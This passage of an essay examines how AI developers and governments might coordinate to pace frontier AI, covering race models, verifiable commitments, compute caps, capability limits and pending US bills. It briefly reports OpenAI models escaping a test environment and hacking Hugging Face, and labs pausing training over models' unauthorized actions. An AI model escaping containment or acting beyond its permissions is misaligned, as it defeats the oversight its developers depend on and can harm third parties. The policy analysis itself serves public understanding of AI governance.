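Neither experiment tests displacement, since players who sign a contract have no other activity where they could keep competing. The researchers also enforced every contract at no cost to the players. Courts can do this for agents working for two companies but not for agents working for two governments, so the results apply much better to markets than to arms races.

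### Promises that others can check

Where no court can enforce an agreement, rivals might show each other how they will decide. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two copies of it cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) works out how eight programs of this general type treat one another, using computer-checked proofs written by people or an AI system.

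Reading an opponent's code used to work badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. Language models are better at it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

This kind of promise could cover more than a treaty clause. If A could read everything B's agents intend to do, A could check that B isn't using the savings from a truce to compete in an area the truce doesn't cover. But B might show one program and run another, and people at B can always overrule the program. Two sellers could also use the same method to keep prices high, with no meeting or message for a competition authority to find.

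Better monitoring would help ordinary truces too, because a truce can survive faster change if rivals notice breaches sooner. For AI itself, one possible check is for inspectors to rerun a sample of the work a company reports and see whether the results match. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reports a finding by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly, given enough information about the first run. Such checks would expose false records but not a data centre the inspectors didn't know about. They could also reveal trade secrets, and the same risk of exposing secrets has kept inspectors out of military sites.

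### Racing for something nobody wants built

The companies building the most capable AI face a coordination problem of their own. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

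In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 100 by winning safely, every firm loses 100 in a disaster no matter which firm causes it, and the risk of disaster rises with the number of firms.

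| Firms | Chance of disaster | Expected value of winning | Expected value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20 | −40 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | −50 |
| 10 | 60% | −20 | −60 |

The critical size here is five. With ten firms, even the winner expects to lose 20, so all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0 to each. Each firm in the race expects −56 on average. If one firm withdrew and the risk fell to 58 percent, that firm would expect −58, so it stays in. A truce that stopped all ten would leave each firm 56 better off.

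In the full model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they slow down too. Commitments that others can check are therefore valuable even without a treaty. Firms in the model also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common rules reduce the pressure to cut safety. So a company that calls for rules while still racing may be sincere.

Other models give different answers. In one by Polborn (2025), adding players makes them less reckless. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race for ever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In the same model, firms find it harder to hold back when they can hide how capable their systems are. Theorists therefore disagree about whether greater danger would end the race, and the answer depends partly on whether a firm that stops can expect others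 to follow.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In a copy of the list from that day, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The total reached 1,324 within a week (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz reports a rough count in which nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent.

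The statement's signers say that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down.

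A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

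The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for that reason, but offered no plan for getting China to join. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies were acting in bad faith because they could simply stop. In the ten-firm example, a firm that stops alone does slightly worse. But Sinofsky has a point if rivals would follow a convincing first move.

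Critics also suspect the big companies of wanting rules that keep out new competitors. The NBER model can't show whether they are right, because a rule that reduces the number of firms would both enrich the remaining firms and make the race safer. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed concentrating the technology, arguing, according to Semafor, that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions."

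From the other side, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the statement progress but said it played down the danger. He wanted the signers to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. The signers might not have agreed on that, since one from OpenAI wrote of a possible indefinite ban and another opposed stopping altogether.

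Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that four days before the statement appeared, OpenAI, Google and Meta had backed a letter supporting AI models that anyone can download. The two positions are hard to combine because once a powerful model is public, anybody with enough chips can keep developing it, and a truce among a few companies no longer covers everyone in the race.

Fortune (2026) reported that by September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions. Both were also reportedly working on more powerful models. Such pauses show that a company can stop for a while without government help, but they provide little evidence about whether rivals would hold back long enough to lose customers or rank.

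### Easier than people think, or harder than nuclear arms control?

Three months before the statement, Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asked what makes it so hard to stop building more dangerous AI. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all said that AI could be a grave danger to humanity. They are rich, powerful and clever, and Hassabis has won a world team championship in the negotiation game Diplomacy. Grace thinks that if the four agreed that they wanted to pause, they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out the inspections. Those people include China's leader, but Grace sees no reason to assume that he wouldn't respond to arguments or incentives.

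Grace's argument consists mostly of questions, and the hardest condition to meet may be that the four agree, because each might accept a pause only on terms that preserved his company's lead. The statement gives Grace some support, although calling for tools is much easier than using them. Amodei signed the statement, Altman's company helped to write it, and The Next Web reports that Hassabis wants an official body to review models before launch.

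In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that coordination on AI is harder than nuclear arms control. Dasdan calls a problem a "structural tragedy" when it is a prisoners' dilemma with two or more players in which an agreement is hard to enforce. Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI worse on all of them. The same AI serves civilian and military purposes, has no good substitute, and brings both profit and power. Dasdan also considers verification impossible and entry cheap.

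The first three of these points are strong. Verification looks less hopeless, because the largest training runs need huge data centres, which are easier to find than a germ laboratory. Competing at the frontier is also so expensive that only a few companies can afford it, although small developers can build on models that others release.

Dasdan cites as evidence the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from no drones to thousands a month within two years despite international talks on weapons. The war is a poor test because armies fighting for survival have far less reason to hold back than companies that trade under the same laws. Dasdan's framework also allows only two choices, so it can't represent a partial slowdown. It helps explain why a complete halt is difficult but doesn't show how much a modest agreement could achieve.

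### Is the future of AI already written?

A more sweeping argument is that no agreement could change much. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, makes this argument in a 2025 essay, "The future of AI is already written", which Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. Mechanize claims that "the tech tree is discovered, not forged", meaning that inventions come in a more or less fixed order once the conditions for them exist. Separate civilizations, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, both developed irrigation, money and professional armies. People could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else matches them. Mechanize thinks AI that fully replaces workers is like nuclear weapons in this respect, and concludes that developers can only hasten it or wait for somebody else to build it.

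This is close to the strong form of the displacement argument, except that the effort moves to another developer instead of another arena. Drago replies that people have often left useful inventions unused. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts, and builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years. Governments also made solar and wind power competitive by paying for them before they were profitable. Drago hopes developers can do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

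Drago's examples refute the claim that every society must develop the same technology in the same order. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that technologies giving a large advantage eventually spread everywhere. The wheel did, and anyone who ignored it to save effort would have been at a disadvantage. Solar power succeeded because it became as cheap as other energy sources, but AI that needs human help may not stay as cheap as AI that doesn't.

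But Mechanize also concedes that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. A ten-year delay would be valuable if it gave researchers time to make AI safer, even if the technology still arrived. Drago complains that Mechanize's position can't be tested, because Mechanize can say that any technology people have done without was not decisive. Mechanize could make its claim testable by giving a date by which full automation must arrive. Both Mechanize and Drago have an interest in the answer, since Mechanize is recruiting engineers to automate jobs and Drago co-founded an AI company that is looking for alternatives.

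### Where effort would go if computing power were capped

Agreements on AI could limit the specialized chips that developers need. According to openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the AI race could not continue at anywhere near its present pace without huge numbers of chips and the energy to run them. Chips are easier to count than ideas, much as missile silos are easier to count than warheads.

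A company facing a cap could try to get more from each chip by hiring better researchers, buying better data or designing more efficient training methods. Companies already compete hard in these ways, and Drago mentions a report that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars. A company could also shift chips from serving customers to research.

How much this would offset the cap depends on whether chips and research are substitutes or complements. Suppose that, without a cap, the number of chips developers use quadruples each year and better methods triple the usefulness of each chip, so effective computing power grows twelvefold a year. The next table shows what could happen if governments froze the number of chips. Displacement is the extra growth from better methods divided by the growth that the freeze stopped, with both measured in doublings.

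| Effect of the freeze on research | Yearly growth from better methods | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Research replaces chips completely | 12× | 100% |
| Extra spending speeds up research | 4× | 21% |
| No effect | 3× | 0% |
| Fewer experiments slow research down | 2× | −29% |

The bottom row is possible because researchers test new methods on chips. Automated research would depend on chips even more, because the AI researchers themselves run on them, so a cap on all chips would also limit their number. A cap on training runs alone would make the top row more plausible, because companies could use the rest of their chips for automated research, the activity that worries the signers most.

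Even a cap on resources that slows every firm down could make the outcome more dangerous. In the NBER model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but it lowers risk only below the critical market size. There, firms use some of the extra resources to improve safety, so a cap can lead them to cut back on safety. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers therefore consider limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

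Another option is to require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes this in a list of ways to pace development, which Mowshowitz discusses in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Companies would have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, and the line between the two is often unclear. For instance, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

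### Limiting what AI can do

A limit on outcomes would apply however a company reached them, so a company couldn't avoid it by switching from more chips to cleverer methods. The limit might require developers to stop when a model can design a biological weapon, or when capabilities grow faster than an agreed rate. The biological weapons treaty similarly bans weapons according to their purpose, and its history shows that purpose is much harder to inspect than equipment.

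*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, would have developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when they find them. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have separately promised something similar.

OpenAI's experience shows the weakness of self-imposed limits. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought the company might have reached the "critical" level at which it had promised to halt development, but OpenAI did not confirm this (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz reports that in August OpenAI did invoke the critical threshold for a model called Astra and locked it down. Altman still intended to push for its release soon.

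An outcome limit would therefore need at least an outside body to judge when a company has reached it. That body would need tests that still work as models improve. The economist Samuel Hammond wrote that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, could no longer measure how long a model can work alone once that time passed about 13 hours. Inspectors would also need access to models that companies use only internally. If a rule covers only releases, a company can keep competing in private by using its best unreleased model to build the next one.

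A safety case would require the developer to show why its system is safe before going further, so inspectors would not need to list every possible danger in advance. This might suit new areas of competition better than a fixed test. It would still depend on judges who understand the technology and aren't under pressure to approve the system.

Hammond proposes starting with a consortium of American companies that would share safety practices, pay for independent testing and coordinate delays. It would need an exemption from competition law, because rivals who jointly limit their output can look like a cartel. Hammond leaves China for later. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks companies shouldn't wait even for the consortium. Irving argues that the danger is now great enough for each company to gain by stopping, so they are not in a prisoners' dilemma. Irving also argues that if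 one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop.

American lawmakers have begun to write rules, but none covers all of this yet. In September, the sponsors of the strongest state AI safety laws urged companies to coordinate the pace of development (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026). By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (the news site Transformer, December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

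| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a limit on outcomes, and its evaluators could see models that a company never releases. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. If AI research speeds up as much as "Pacing the Frontier" warns it might, the systems the Act was written for could be several generations old by then.
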